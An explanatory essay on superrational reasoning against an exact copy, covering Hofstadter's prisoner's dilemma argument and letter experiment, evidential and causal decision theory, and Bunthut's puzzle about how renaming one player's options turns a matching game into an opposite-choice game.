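# Superrational reasoning against a copy of yourself, and why renaming one player's options can change the result

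## Superrationality and the argument from playing a copy

Superrationality is a way of choosing in a game where all the players reason alike. A superrational player assumes that everyone who thinks the problem through will reach the same choice, and therefore picks the option that is best if everybody picks it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the idea in his June 1983 Scientific American column, which ran under the line "The calculus of cooperation is tested through a lottery" and was reprinted in his *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

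Superrationality is simplest to test in a game against a copy, meaning another player who reasons exactly as you do, in a situation you cannot tell from your own. It seems safe to assume that you and a copy will make the same choice, but this does not always help. If two copies each pick heads or tails, they will win a prize for picking the same side but miss a prize for picking different sides. Renaming one player's options, so that "heads" means tails and "tails" means heads, turns each game into the other. We need some terms from decision theory and game theory to state properly the question of why this renaming should matter to an argument about rational choice.

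### Games, strategies and equilibria

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a game by its players, each player's options, and each player's payoff for every combination of options. Each player wants to maximize their own payoff. In a one-shot game, the players choose once and never meet again, so they can't learn each other's habits or retaliate later.

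A payoff table shows all of this for a game with two players. Here is the one Hofstadter used, in dollars. One player (Row) chooses a row, the other (Column) chooses a column, and the first number in each cell goes to Row.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences. In the story, a prosecutor invites two prisoners in separate cells to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they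 get token sentences. Staying silent corresponds to C and confessing to D. The exact payoffs don't matter as long as a player gets the most for defecting alone, less when both cooperate, still less when both defect, and the least for cooperating alone.

If Column plays C, Row gets 5 from D and 3 from C. If Column plays D, Row gets 1 from D and 0 from C. Row does better with D either way, so D strictly dominates C. The same holds for Column.

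A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only equilibrium of this game is for both players to play D, where a player who switched alone would fall from 1 to 0. Both would do better if they both played C, which gives them 3 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by switching alone. Because the equilibrium is worse for both players, Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the dilemma as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

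Other games have several equilibria. A small example comes from Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, where two people gain only if they choose the same dish:

| | Sushi | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| **Sushi** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pizza** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sushi and both pizza are equilibria here, although everyone prefers the pizza.

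A pure strategy picks one option for certain, such as playing C or ordering pizza. A mixed strategy picks options with set probabilities, for instance by tossing a coin. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma privately tosses a separate fair coin, each of the four cells comes up a quarter of the time and each player can expect (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 dollars.

Fourny defines a game as symmetric if all players have the same options and the payoffs stay the same when the players trade places. Both tables meet this definition. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing, whether they are the row player or the column player.

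Relabelling means renaming a player's options without changing their consequences. Suppose Column's menu lists the sushi as "dish 1" and the pizza as "dish 2". The meals and payoffs stay the same, but the game no longer meets the literal definition of symmetry, because one player chooses between sushi and pizza and the other between two numbered dishes.

### Hofstadter's argument and his letter

Hofstadter was uneasy with the standard verdict on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that two rational players defect and take a dollar each. His argument for cooperating goes like this:

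1. All the players rely on reasoning alone, and they all know this about one another.
2. If reasoning dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to everyone, because a valid argument compels anybody who follows it.
3. So either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D.
4. All C pays each player $3 and all D pays each player $1. A rational player prefers $3, and chooses C.

This inference, "we will choose the same, so I should choose what is best if we both choose it", is the superrational argument. The third step is crucial. The case for defecting compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, and each comparison uses a cell where the two players choose differently. Without those cells, the only comparison left is between 3 and 1. Hofstadter also checked whether a common mixed strategy could do better. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars,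 which rises until *p* reaches 1, so certain cooperation is best.

Hofstadter tested the idea informally. He sent twenty friends a letter asking each for a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would serve as their move against each of the other nineteen. He told them not to consult anyone and to aim to make as much money as possible rather than to beat the others. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would get $95.

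Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector collected $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator got $15, less than the $19 each player would have received if everyone had defected.

The reasons Hofstadter's friends gave are more informative than the count. David Policansky made the dominance argument by comparing the choice to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but he could not justify it because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning Hofstadter hoped for. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate, which was very nearly right. But he then treated his prediction as a fixed fact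 about other people, worked out his best reply to it, and defected. Among the cooperators, Daniel Dennett said he would sooner be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick somebody else into buying it, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter thought both had given the right answer for the wrong reasons.

The argument is about players who rely on reasoning alone and know that the others do too, so none of this refutes it. In his letter, Hofstadter called the friends very bright but did not state this condition, which he later regretted. The result does suggest that the condition is hard to meet. A friend who cooperated expecting the rest to do the same was wrong about fourteen of the other nineteen, and would have made $39 by defecting.

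Hofstadter found that many people thought the statement "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" implied something occult. He replied with an analogy to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in Belknap County, New Hampshire, and a schoolboy in Modoc County, California, both divide 507 by 13 and write down 39. They agree without communicating because the problem has one answer and each of them works it out. If other people's answers are already sealed in envelopes, someone who hurriedly wrote 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes their belief about what is in the envelopes without changing the contents. For Hofstadter, the same applies to choosing between C and D, even when the other players sealed their answers a week ago.

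This seems a sufficient answer to the charge of magic, but the analogy has a gap. The answer to 507 divided by 13 is 39 whatever anyone expects the others to write, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma use their expected agreement as a premise in working out the answer. Hofstadter saw this and called his solution "a benign circle of logic". The same circular reasoning supports D equally well, because a player convinced that reason requires defection should expect the others to defect. The players need the comparison of payoffs in the fourth step to choose between C and D.

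The second step is also conditional, since it applies only if reasoning dictates an answer. Bob Wolf, a mathematician and friend of Hofstadter's, held that the letter posed a paradox with no rational solution, and that he should therefore defect, since D paid better. Hofstadter fairly objected to the "therefore". Wolf's premise is harder to dismiss, because if reasoning dictates no answer, nobody can use the agreement of ideal reasoners to predict what the others will choose.

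### From ideal reasoners to exact copies

Hofstadter's premise is about people who may have little in common besides their rationality, and who agree because each of them reaches the correct answer. The puzzle about names relies on the stronger premise that the other player is an exact copy in an identical situation.

David Lewis (1979) wrote in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that one could predict whether he would take a sum of money by making a replica of him, putting it in "a replica of my predicament", and watching what it does. An atom-for-atom duplicate would work well. The essay *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, a great distance apart. Both receive identical inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard, and some markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself.

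Copies agree whether or not they reason well. Lewis remarks in a footnote that two prisoners may be alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. If the schoolgirl slips and writes 49, an exact copy of her in an identical classroom also writes 49, while the boy in Modoc County still writes 39. So Wolf's worry doesn't apply to copies. Even if reason doesn't settle a choice, two copies will make the same one, provided that nothing random enters into it and their situations are the same in every detail they can notice.

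The stronger premise also removes a problem Hofstadter called "reverberant doubt". It arose from a game Wolf invented, in which twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems obvious at first, but then a player realizes that one of the twenty might waver. That thought is itself a small waver, and the others are presumably having it too, so the doubt grows until pushing seems the only sensible choice. A player who faces a single exact copy has no such reason to push, because the copy cannot push while the player refrains.

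People who accept the argument for copies often reject it for everyone else. In a comment on gwern's post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012) on the forum LessWrong, orthonormal wrote that he would cooperate without hesitation against copies of himself but defect against traditional game theorists, because they would not be thinking along these lines. Caspar Oesterheld replied that someone who has only just come up with the argument, and knows nothing of how others reason, should treat their own decision as strong evidence about what others will decide. Both comments concern how well one's own choice predicts another person's, a question that has a definite answer when the other person is a copy.

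How a player should act on "if I choose C, so will my copy" is less settled. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of her copy's, and weighs each option by the probability of the copy's choice given her own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for the case of an exact replica. With Hofstadter's payoffs, this makes C worth 3 and D worth 1, so she cooperates.

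A causal decision theorist accepts that the choices will match but denies that hers affects the copy's. She therefore uses the same probability *q* that the copy cooperates whichever option she is assessing. C is then worth 3*q* and D is worth 1 + 4*q*, so D is always worth more. Cooperating is, to use a phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "auspicious but not efficacious".

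On the evidential reading, the other player need not be a perfect copy. Lewis, who would himself defect however alike the prisoners were, calculated that with a million dollars and a thousand at stake, evidential and causal reasoning recommend different choices once the estimated reliability of the match exceeds 50.05 per cent. The threshold is higher with Hofstadter's smaller stakes. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *x*, C is worth 3*x* and D is worth 5 − 4*x*, so C is worth more only when *x* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

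### Which choices count as the same

In a payoff table, the outcomes that survive the third step of the argument lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Fourny uses this to define a Hofstadter equilibrium for symmetric games. An option *v* gives such an equilibrium if every player gets at least as much when all choose *v* as when all choose any other single option. In the prisoner's dilemma, that option is C. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. Both swerve in the Hofstadter equilibrium, but in the game's two pure-strategy Nash equilibria one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Those two outcomes are off the diagonal, so a player who reasons this way never considers them.

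But a table has a meaningful diagonal only if somebody has matched Row's options with Column's. When both players' options are named C and D, they are matched by name, which is easy to overlook. Formal treatments tend to assume a matching from the start. Fourny requires the players to have identical sets of options, and so does *Superrational types* (2018), which warns that in games that are not symmetric, options with the same name can lead to consequences that the players rank quite differently. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) calls definitions that treat equal names as equivalent "label-dependent". *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (2017) assumes one shared set of options, with the stated aim of avoiding the complication of symmetries among the options themselves.

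Tewolde and colleagues take a broader notion of symmetry from a 1951 paper by John Nash. It doesn't require shared names, because the options can be swapped along with the players. In their example, one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ. Swapping the players while keeping the names changes the payoffs, but also swapping heads and tails for one player restores them.

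A player who reasons "my copy will do the same" is relying on a pairing, a rule for which of the copy's options counts as the same as each of their own. The payoffs alone do not determine this pairing. In Hofstadter's presentation of the prisoner's dilemma, both players' options were already paired by the labels C and D.

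## Two penny games that differ only in one player's names

The simplest version of the puzzle about names comes from Bunthut's *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work. (Bunthut is a username.) It uses two games in which each player chooses heads or tails without hearing from the other. In the matching game, each player gets 1 if the choices are the same and 0 otherwise:

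| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the opposite-choice game, each player gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they are the same:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players always win or lose together, so neither has any reason to exploit the other. This makes both games different from the prisoner's dilemma and from Matching Pennies, the earlier penny game with one winner and one loser.

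The second game is the first with only Column's options renamed, so that heads becomes "tails" and tails becomes "heads". In the first game, Row and Column get 1 each when both choose heads. After the renaming, the same two acts are called "heads" for Row and "tails" for Column. They still pay 1 each, so the top left entry moves to the top right. The other three entries also move one place sideways, which gives the second table. Renaming Row's options instead of Column's has the same effect. Renaming both players' options changes nothing, because any two choices that matched before still match.

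This renaming leaves the game symmetric by the literal definition, unlike the renaming of the dishes on Column's menu. Both players still choose between heads and tails, and the payoffs stay the same when the players trade places. Both penny games also meet a stricter condition, which Ham (2018) calls full anonymity in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*. Under this condition, all players get the same payoff, and it depends only on which options they choose, not on who chooses which. A defender of superrationality therefore can't dismiss the opposite-choice game as the wrong kind of game for the theory.

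### The superrational argument in each game

Suppose Row and Column are copies. In the matching game, each can reason that the other will make the same choice, so both will get 1. This is true of heads and of tails, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Bunthut's player picks heads because it comes first in the alphabet, or for some other silly reason. This works because the copy has the same reason and acts on it too. With a stranger who was equally likely to say heads or tails, the player would win only half the time.

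Exact copying matters more in the matching game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, players who choose alike can reach only two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of these has a higher payoff, so the players can choose it. In the matching game the two payoffs are equal, so ideal reasoners who share only their rationality could get stuck between heads and tails.

In the opposite-choice game, the copies can again reason that they will make the same choice. But two heads or two tails now pay 0, so neither pure strategy can win, and the copies can win only by randomizing. If each copy plays heads with probability *p*, and their coins land independently, their choices differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability peaks at one half, when *p* is one half. A fair coin is therefore the best common strategy in this game, but the worst in the matching game, where the copies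 win with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Even the payoff of one half requires whoever runs the game to give the copies independent random numbers, which Bunthut treats as a kindness. Otherwise, exact copies in identical surroundings would get the same result from their random number generators and lose the opposite-choice game whatever they do.

This table gives the expected payoff from the best available play in each game:

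| | Stranger who picks at random | Copy, with independent coins | Copy, with coins that always land alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Opposite-choice game** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two games are worth the same against the stranger. Replacing the stranger with a copy adds half a point in the matching game. In the opposite-choice game, it adds nothing, or subtracts half a point if the coins land alike.

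### Standard theory finds the same equilibria

The matching game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose heads, both choose tails, or each tosses a fair coin. To check the last one, suppose Column plays heads with probability *q*. Row then expects *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, and these are equal only when *q* is one half. The same is true for Column, so when both toss fair coins, neither player gains by switching.

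The opposite-choice game also has three equilibria: Row plays heads and Column plays tails, Row plays tails and Column plays heads, or each tosses a fair coin. Renaming Column's options turns the first game's equilibria into these. Both playing heads becomes the first, both playing tails becomes the second, and the fair coins stay the same. The payoffs are 1, 1 and one half in each game. Bunthut wrote in a comment under the post, "Changing the labels doesn't make a difference classically."

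The games differ in which equilibria have both players following the same strategy. Ham recalls a theorem from Nash's 1951 paper that every symmetric game has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed, that stays the same when the players trade places. All three equilibria of the matching game have this property. In the opposite-choice game, only the equilibrium in which both players flip fair coins has it, and its expected payoff is just one half. The other two equilibria have higher payoffs but require the players to do different things, which two exact copies can't arrange.

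So under standard theory, two strangers face the same problem in both games. There are two equally good outcomes, and the payoffs give them no reason to aim for one over the other. Being copies solves this problem in the matching game but makes it impossible to solve in the other game.

### Bunthut's conclusion

Bunthut thinks that both arguments are correct, though a result like this might suggest that one of them contains a mistake. A player who faces an exact copy will win the matching game but can't count on winning the opposite-choice game.

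A better theory of rationality wouldn't help. If the player adopted one, the copy would adopt it too and apply it to an identical situation. They would both choose heads or both choose tails, whichever the theory recommended. A theory that recommends tossing a coin does no better than one half. Bunthut therefore regards the difference between the games as "unfixable in principle", although a classical condition on rationality requires that names not matter.

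The conclusion is aimed at people with high hopes for theories that generalize superrationality. According to LessWrong's *Superrationality*, Hofstadter never published a full theory, but his examples suggest some principles, such as reasoning as if you controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game. Eliezer Yudkowsky shared this intuition and developed it in functional decision theory. An agent following such a theory chooses as though it were setting the output of its reasoning procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a copy.

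According to Bunthut, people expected such theories to tidy up game theory. Every game would have a single solution, and players who were rational, and knew this about one another, would reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the opposite-choice game, however, two copies whose coins land alike get 0 each, even though two cells of the table would give them both 1. In the matching game, heads and tails are equally good, and only something like alphabetical order decides between them. Bunthut said more bluntly in a comment that the aim was to show that these theories would be even less neat than classical game theory.

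The claim about what copies can achieve seems right. The complaint about Pareto optimality is weaker, because it depends on which outcomes we count as available. If the coins land alike, the copies can reach only the two cells where they choose the same side, and both pay 0. No two exact copies could do better, so it is hard to fault the theory they follow for missing a better outcome. The example does count against the view that the payoff table alone shows what rational players can achieve.

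The copies also don't need a unique solution to the matching game, because any tie-breaking rule works if they share it. The effect of the renaming is harder to dismiss, and most comments on the post are about it.

### Are they really the same game?

One commenter denied that the games are equivalent. A bijection between two sets pairs off their members one to one. Two structured objects usually count as equivalent only if there is an isomorphism between them, which is a bijection that also preserves the structure. The commenter proposed treating a game as a set of labels together with whatever the players can reason about. Swapping one player's labels is then a bijection but not an isomorphism, because it doesn't preserve everything the players can reason about.

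Ham defines a game bijection as a map that pairs the players of one game with those of the other and renames each player's options separately. With separate renamings, we can leave Row's names alone and swap Column's, which turns the matching game into the opposite-choice game with every payoff intact. By that standard the games are equivalent. If we allow only a single renaming that applies to both players, we can either leave all the names alone or swap heads and tails for both. Each game then stays exactly as it was, so neither can be turned into the other under this stricter standard.

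Bunthut replied that what counts as an isomorphism depends on what we want to preserve. If we insist on preserving everything that affects the right choice, then of course the games are different, but this explains nothing. If the correct move in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots, somebody could say in the same way that a dilemma with sunspots and one without are not isomorphic.

This is a good reply to the objection as first stated. Adopting the stricter standard just because it separates the two games would restate the puzzle in mathematical language. We need an independent reason to think that shared names matter to these players in a way that sunspots don't.

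The commenter then made a more useful point, using rings as an example. A ring is a number system with addition and multiplication in which 0 and 1 have special roles, because adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing. If we identify these roles by the names "0" and "1", swapping the names breaks the structure. If we keep a separate record of which element plays which role, we can rename the elements however we like and update the record to match. The commenter suggested doing the same for the penny games, by recording separately which decision is called heads and which is called tails.

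In the terms used here, this makes the pairing an explicit part of the game. The matching game includes a record that pairs Row's heads with Column's heads and Row's tails with Column's tails, and players win by choosing paired options. If we swap Column's names and update the record, Row's heads is paired with the option now called "tails". The payoff table is now that of the opposite-choice game, but paired choices still win. In Bunthut's opposite-choice game, the record pairs heads with heads, and paired choices lose. So two different games share the same payoff table. The commenter didn't explain why a pairing by name should be the one that predicts a copy's behaviour.

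How strictly we define equivalence between problems also matters beyond the penny games. Skalse (2021) considers an argument in decision theory that a stricter standard would invalidate. But that standard would also change how we compare decision theories on problems already in the literature, including Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box with money or left it empty depending on what it expects the player to do. A stricter standard may therefore undo other comparisons that people want to keep.

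### Can we suppose that a copy chooses differently?

Another commenter asked which superrational reasoning was supposed to give different results. In the version without coins, a superrational player's two options are both worth 1 in the matching game and both worth 0 in the opposite-choice game. The commenter argued that the apparent difference comes from asking what happens if "I say heads and my copy says tails", and that this supposition is incoherent.

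Bunthut answered that describing the game requires only conditional statements and that a conditional can be true even when its first part is impossible. "If you say heads and your copy says tails, you will get 1" is true in the same way as "if 1 + 1 = 3, the circle can be squared".

The statement about the circle is true only on a reading of "if" that makes every conditional with an impossible first part true. On that reading, "If you say heads and your copy says tails, you will get 0" is also true. So we can't use such conditionals to decide what belongs in the cells where the players choose differently.

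Bunthut could give a better answer. The payoffs come from a general rule that whoever runs the game would apply to any two players. We could check what the rule pays when one player picks heads and the other picks tails by having two strangers play. And if the copies toss independent coins, they will land on different sides half the time. So it is coherent to suppose that the copies choose differently, even though exact copies won't do so without independent coins.

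The commenter is still right that the two games look different to a superrational player, who ignores the cells where the players choose differently. One game then offers a choice between 1 and 1, and the other a choice between 0 and 0. Renaming one player's options hides this difference by swapping the cells that the player considers with the cells that the player ignores. But to know which cells to ignore, the player must already have paired each of its own options with one of the other player's, and the payoffs don't determine that pairing.

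### Agreement and symmetry breaking

Adam Shimi, whose background is in distributed computing, the study of how separately running processes coordinate, was not surprised by the result. The matching game corresponds to the field's problem of agreement, in which all the processes must settle on the same value. The opposite-choice game corresponds to symmetry breaking, in which they must end up with different values, for instance so that one can act as leader.

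Suppose two processes run the same program and can't communicate. Agreement is easy, because the program can output 0 every time. Symmetry breaking is impossible without randomness, because both processes always produce the same output. Shimi regarded these as fundamentally different problems, and saw no reason to expect rationality to solve both if it can solve one.

Bunthut had not claimed that it should. The post's argument was that rationality can't solve both, and that people should lower their expectations accordingly. So Shimi's observation supports the conclusion more than it opposes it. (The two went on to disagree about whether messages between the copies would help, which turns on whether the copies have independent coins.)

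The comparison makes the result less mysterious. People who build systems out of identical programs have good reason to treat "do the same" and "do something different" as separate tasks, and no one faults a program for failing at a task that no program could do. But the comparison depends on 0 meaning the same thing for both processes, so it explains why a copy is good at agreeing and bad at differing without explaining what makes two choices the same.

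### What the payoff table leaves out

Abram Demski, another commenter, accepted that both arguments could be correct, given the right details, but drew a different lesson from them. Game theorists are normally comfortable saying that it doesn't matter how we name the options or number the players, but their players normally know which player they are. This matters in the opposite-choice game, because a copy who can't tell whether they are Row or Column can't carry out an obvious plan, in which Row chooses heads and Column chooses tails.

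Demski asked whether the two players and their surroundings are physically the same, as far as the players can tell. If they are, it is hard for the players to choose differently. We can't learn whether they are the same from the payoff table, because a game is a very abstract description of a physical situation and usually leaves such facts out. Bunthut replied that the players in the post have to be the same in this sense, because this is the case in which we know they will act alike. Copies in the prisoner's dilemma wouldn't have to make the same choice either if each could see a different number.

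Demski's comment gives the reason missing from the argument about isomorphisms. Two copies make the same choice because they receive the same inputs, including the words "heads" and "tails". If one copy reads "heads" and picks it, so does the other. Names therefore affect what these players do, whereas nothing in the example connects their choices to sunspots. Bunthut partly anticipated this in the post, noting that whether two copies are physically the same can depend on the details of the symbols in front of them, while the symmetry of a game on paper does not.

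I think this answers the charge of inconsistency. Bunthut's matching game consists of a payoff table and the fact that the players will choose options with the same name. If we swap Column's names in the table, we have to swap them in that fact too, so it becomes "the players will choose options with different names". With this new fact, the opposite-choice table pays both players 1 for certain, as the matching game did. Bunthut's second game has the new table but keeps the old fact, so it differs from the first game in how the other player will behave, not just in what one player's options are called.

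Bunthut's point about neatness still holds. A classical game theorist can list the equilibria of either penny game from its payoff table, without knowing who the players are or what they see. But a superrational player can't tell from the table alone whether the game is worth 1 or 0 against a copy.

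## The prisoner's dilemma with one player's buttons renamed

Renaming one player's options turns a penny game that copies always win into one they can't count on winning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same operation does no harm. Suppose each player has two buttons, marked C and D, and somebody swaps the markings on Column's buttons. Column now cooperates by pressing D and defects by pressing C:

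| | Column presses C (defects) | Column presses D (cooperates) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row presses C (cooperates)** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Row presses D (defects)** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If the players paired their buttons by name, the superrational argument would fail, because neither button would be best for both players if both pressed it. When both press C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. When both press D, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0.

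But they have no reason to pair the buttons by name, because they can tell from the payoffs what each button does. D strictly dominates C for Row, and C now strictly dominates D for Column. If both players press their dominated button, they get 3 each, and if both press their dominant one, they get 1 each. So by the superrational argument, both players should still cooperate, with Row pressing C and Column pressing D.

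The renamed dilemma also differs from the opposite-choice game in that the two players would need different instructions. In the renamed dilemma, Row's instructions would include "if you both press C, you get 0", while Column's would include "if you both press C, you get 5". The players are therefore not in identical situations, so being copies no longer guarantees that they will press buttons with the same name. In the opposite-choice game, both players read "you get 1 if your choices differ". Exact copies can face that game as well as the matching game, which is why renaming causes trouble in the opposite-choice game.

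### A test for renamed games

We can work out which games allow this. Let *u*₁(*a*, *b*) be Row's payoff when Row chooses *a* and Column chooses *b*, and let *u*₂(*a*, *b*) be Column's payoff from the same two choices. If exact copies are in identical situations, a player who chooses *b* against *a* must get the same payoff in either position. So for all *a* and *b*:

*u*₂(*a*, *b*) = *u*₁(*b*, *a*)

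This is the literal definition of symmetry for two players, which Fourny describes as a requirement for the players' reasoning to be identical.

We now rename Column's options using a permutation π, which rearranges the list of options so that Column's option *b* does what π*b* did before. When Row chooses *a* and Column chooses *b*, Row gets *u*₁(*a*, π*b*). Column gets *u*₂(*a*, π*b*), which equals *u*₁(π*b*, *a*) because the original game was symmetric.

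Copies can face the renamed game only if it is symmetric too. Column's payoff from *a* and *b* must equal Row's payoff when Row chooses *b* and Column chooses *a*, which is now *u*₁(*b*, π*a*). This gives the test, which must hold for all *a* and *b*:

*u*₁(π*b*, *a*) = *u*₁(*b*, π*a*)

With two options, C and D, the only renaming that changes anything swaps them. If *a* and *b* are both C, the test requires *u*₁(D, C) = *u*₁(C, D). If *a* is C and *b* is D, it requires *u*₁(C, C) = *u*₁(D, D). The other two cases repeat these equations. So both players must get payoff *x* whenever they choose the same name and payoff *y* whenever they choose different names.

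If *x* is larger than *y*, this is the matching game, apart from the scale of the payoffs. If *y* is larger, it is the opposite-choice game. If they are equal, the players' choices don't affect the payoffs. No other game with two options passes the test.

The prisoner's dilemma would pass only if 3 equalled 1 and 5 equalled 0. Chicken fails too. In the version in *Superrational types*, each driver gets −10 if both go straight and 0 if both yield. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. In a comment under *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, Abram Demski called chicken similar to the opposite-choice game. The equilibria are similar, but each driver in chicken can tell yielding from going straight by the payoffs, so renaming one driver's options can't give copies a different game.

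As in the penny games, renaming both players' options in the same way never matters. The payoffs become *u*₁(π*a*, π*b*) for Row and *u*₁(π*b*, π*a*) for Column, so the new game is symmetric whatever the old payoffs were, and the pairing by name is unchanged.

If a renaming passes the test, copies can face the renamed game, but the result may not change. Without coins, the most that copies can get by choosing alike is the largest value of *u*₁(*a*, *a*) before the renaming and the largest value of *u*₁(*a*, π*a*) after it. With two options these are *x* and *y*, so the result changes unless the two are equal. With more options it can stay the same. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a spare D button that does the same thing as the first. Swapping the names of Column's two D buttons passes the test, but copies still get 3 each by pressing C.

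The test requires exact equality, so a very small change in the payoffs can change the result. Suppose two heads give each player 1.01 in the matching game, and two tails still give 1. After we swap Column's names, Row sees that heads against tails gives 1.01, while Column sees that tails against heads gives 1.01. Each can identify their part of the best outcome, so two players who reason from the payoffs will reach it. Without the extra 0.01, they are back in the opposite-choice game. Tewolde and colleagues argue that exact matches between payoffs are still common in practice, particularly in situations people have designed.

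### How many pairings the payoffs allow

We can also state the test in terms of player-swapping symmetries. These exchange the two players, renaming options if necessary, without changing any payoffs. If copies can face the renamed game, then exchanging the players while keeping the new names is such a symmetry. In the old names, it pairs Row's *b* with Column's π*b*. So the original game must have a symmetry with this pairing as well as one that pairs options by name.

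In the prisoner's dilemma, only one outcome pays 3 to both players. A symmetry that swaps the players must leave that outcome unchanged, so it must pair Row's C with Column's C, and therefore D with D. The payoffs thus allow only one such symmetry. The same reasoning works for chicken, where only one outcome pays 0 to both drivers.

In the matching game, both players get 1 if they both choose heads or both choose tails. An exchange of the players can leave "both heads" where it is, which pairs one player's heads with the other's heads, or move it to "both tails", which pairs heads with tails. Both exchanges preserve the payoffs, and the opposite-choice game also allows both. Whatever fixes the pairing in these games must therefore lie outside the payoff table, for instance in how the copies are built.

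Ham calls a pairing a "matching" (not in the sense used in "matching game"). There are two possible pairings when each player has two options, and six when each has three. To classify a game, he first looks for a pairing in which paired options always give the players equal payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out pairing C with D, because that outcome gives one player 0 and the other 5. He then checks whether exchanging the players according to the pairing preserves the other payoffs.

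The Battle of the Sexes, another standard game, shows that shared names can suggest the wrong pairing. Row and Column want to go out together, but Row prefers boxing and Column prefers the ballet:

| | Column chooses boxing | Column chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

According to *Superrational types*, this game has no superrational solution because the players disagree about which common choice is best. For mixed strategies, the paper's calculation finds the common probabilities that minimize each player's payoff instead of those that maximize it, but the players disagree about the maximizing probabilities too. The conclusion that the game has no solution depends on pairing one player's boxing with the other's.

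Exchanging the players must turn the outcome with payoffs (2, 1) into the one with payoffs (1, 2), so it has to pair Row's boxing with Column's ballet. If we rename the options "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", the game becomes symmetric, and two copies can face the same decision.

Copies don't do well in this game. If both choose their own favourite, or both choose the other's, they go to different places and get 0. If each chooses their own favourite with probability *p*, using independent coins, each expects 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 3/4. This is slightly more than the 2/3 each expects in the game's mixed equilibrium, but less than either would get from an evening together. So copies can do badly in a game that rewards different choices even when the payoffs make clear which of one player's options corresponds to which of the other's. In the opposite-choice game, they have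 both this problem and the problem of names.

Some games have a symmetry that exchanges the players but no pairing of their options. One is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins and the other loses. Tewolde and colleagues call Row's options up and down and Column's left and right. Their symmetry sends up to left, left to down, down to right, and right back to up. A pairing has to work in both directions, but this symmetry sends left to down, not back to up. The only other symmetry that exchanges the players follows the same cycle backwards, so it fails too. Copies therefore can't face Matching Pennies, whatever the options are called. We would expect this, because copies who choose alike must get the same payoff, and this game always pays the players different amounts.

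Economists who study coordination make a similar distinction between payoffs and names. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine a player who asks a consultant for advice on an unfamiliar game. The consultant first works out which options the payoffs distinguish, and only then looks at the labels. If the payoffs distinguish two options, the labels add no information. In the matching game with two options, only their arbitrary names distinguish the options, and it is equally arbitrary that both players' options have the same names.

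The distinctions can depend on payoffs elsewhere in the table. In one of their examples, Row has three options and Column has two:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |
| **Middle** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The middle and bottom rows alone form a matching game, with nothing to distinguish one row from the other. But left and right give different payoffs against top, so the consultant can tell left from right, and therefore middle from bottom, even if neither player intends to use the top row.

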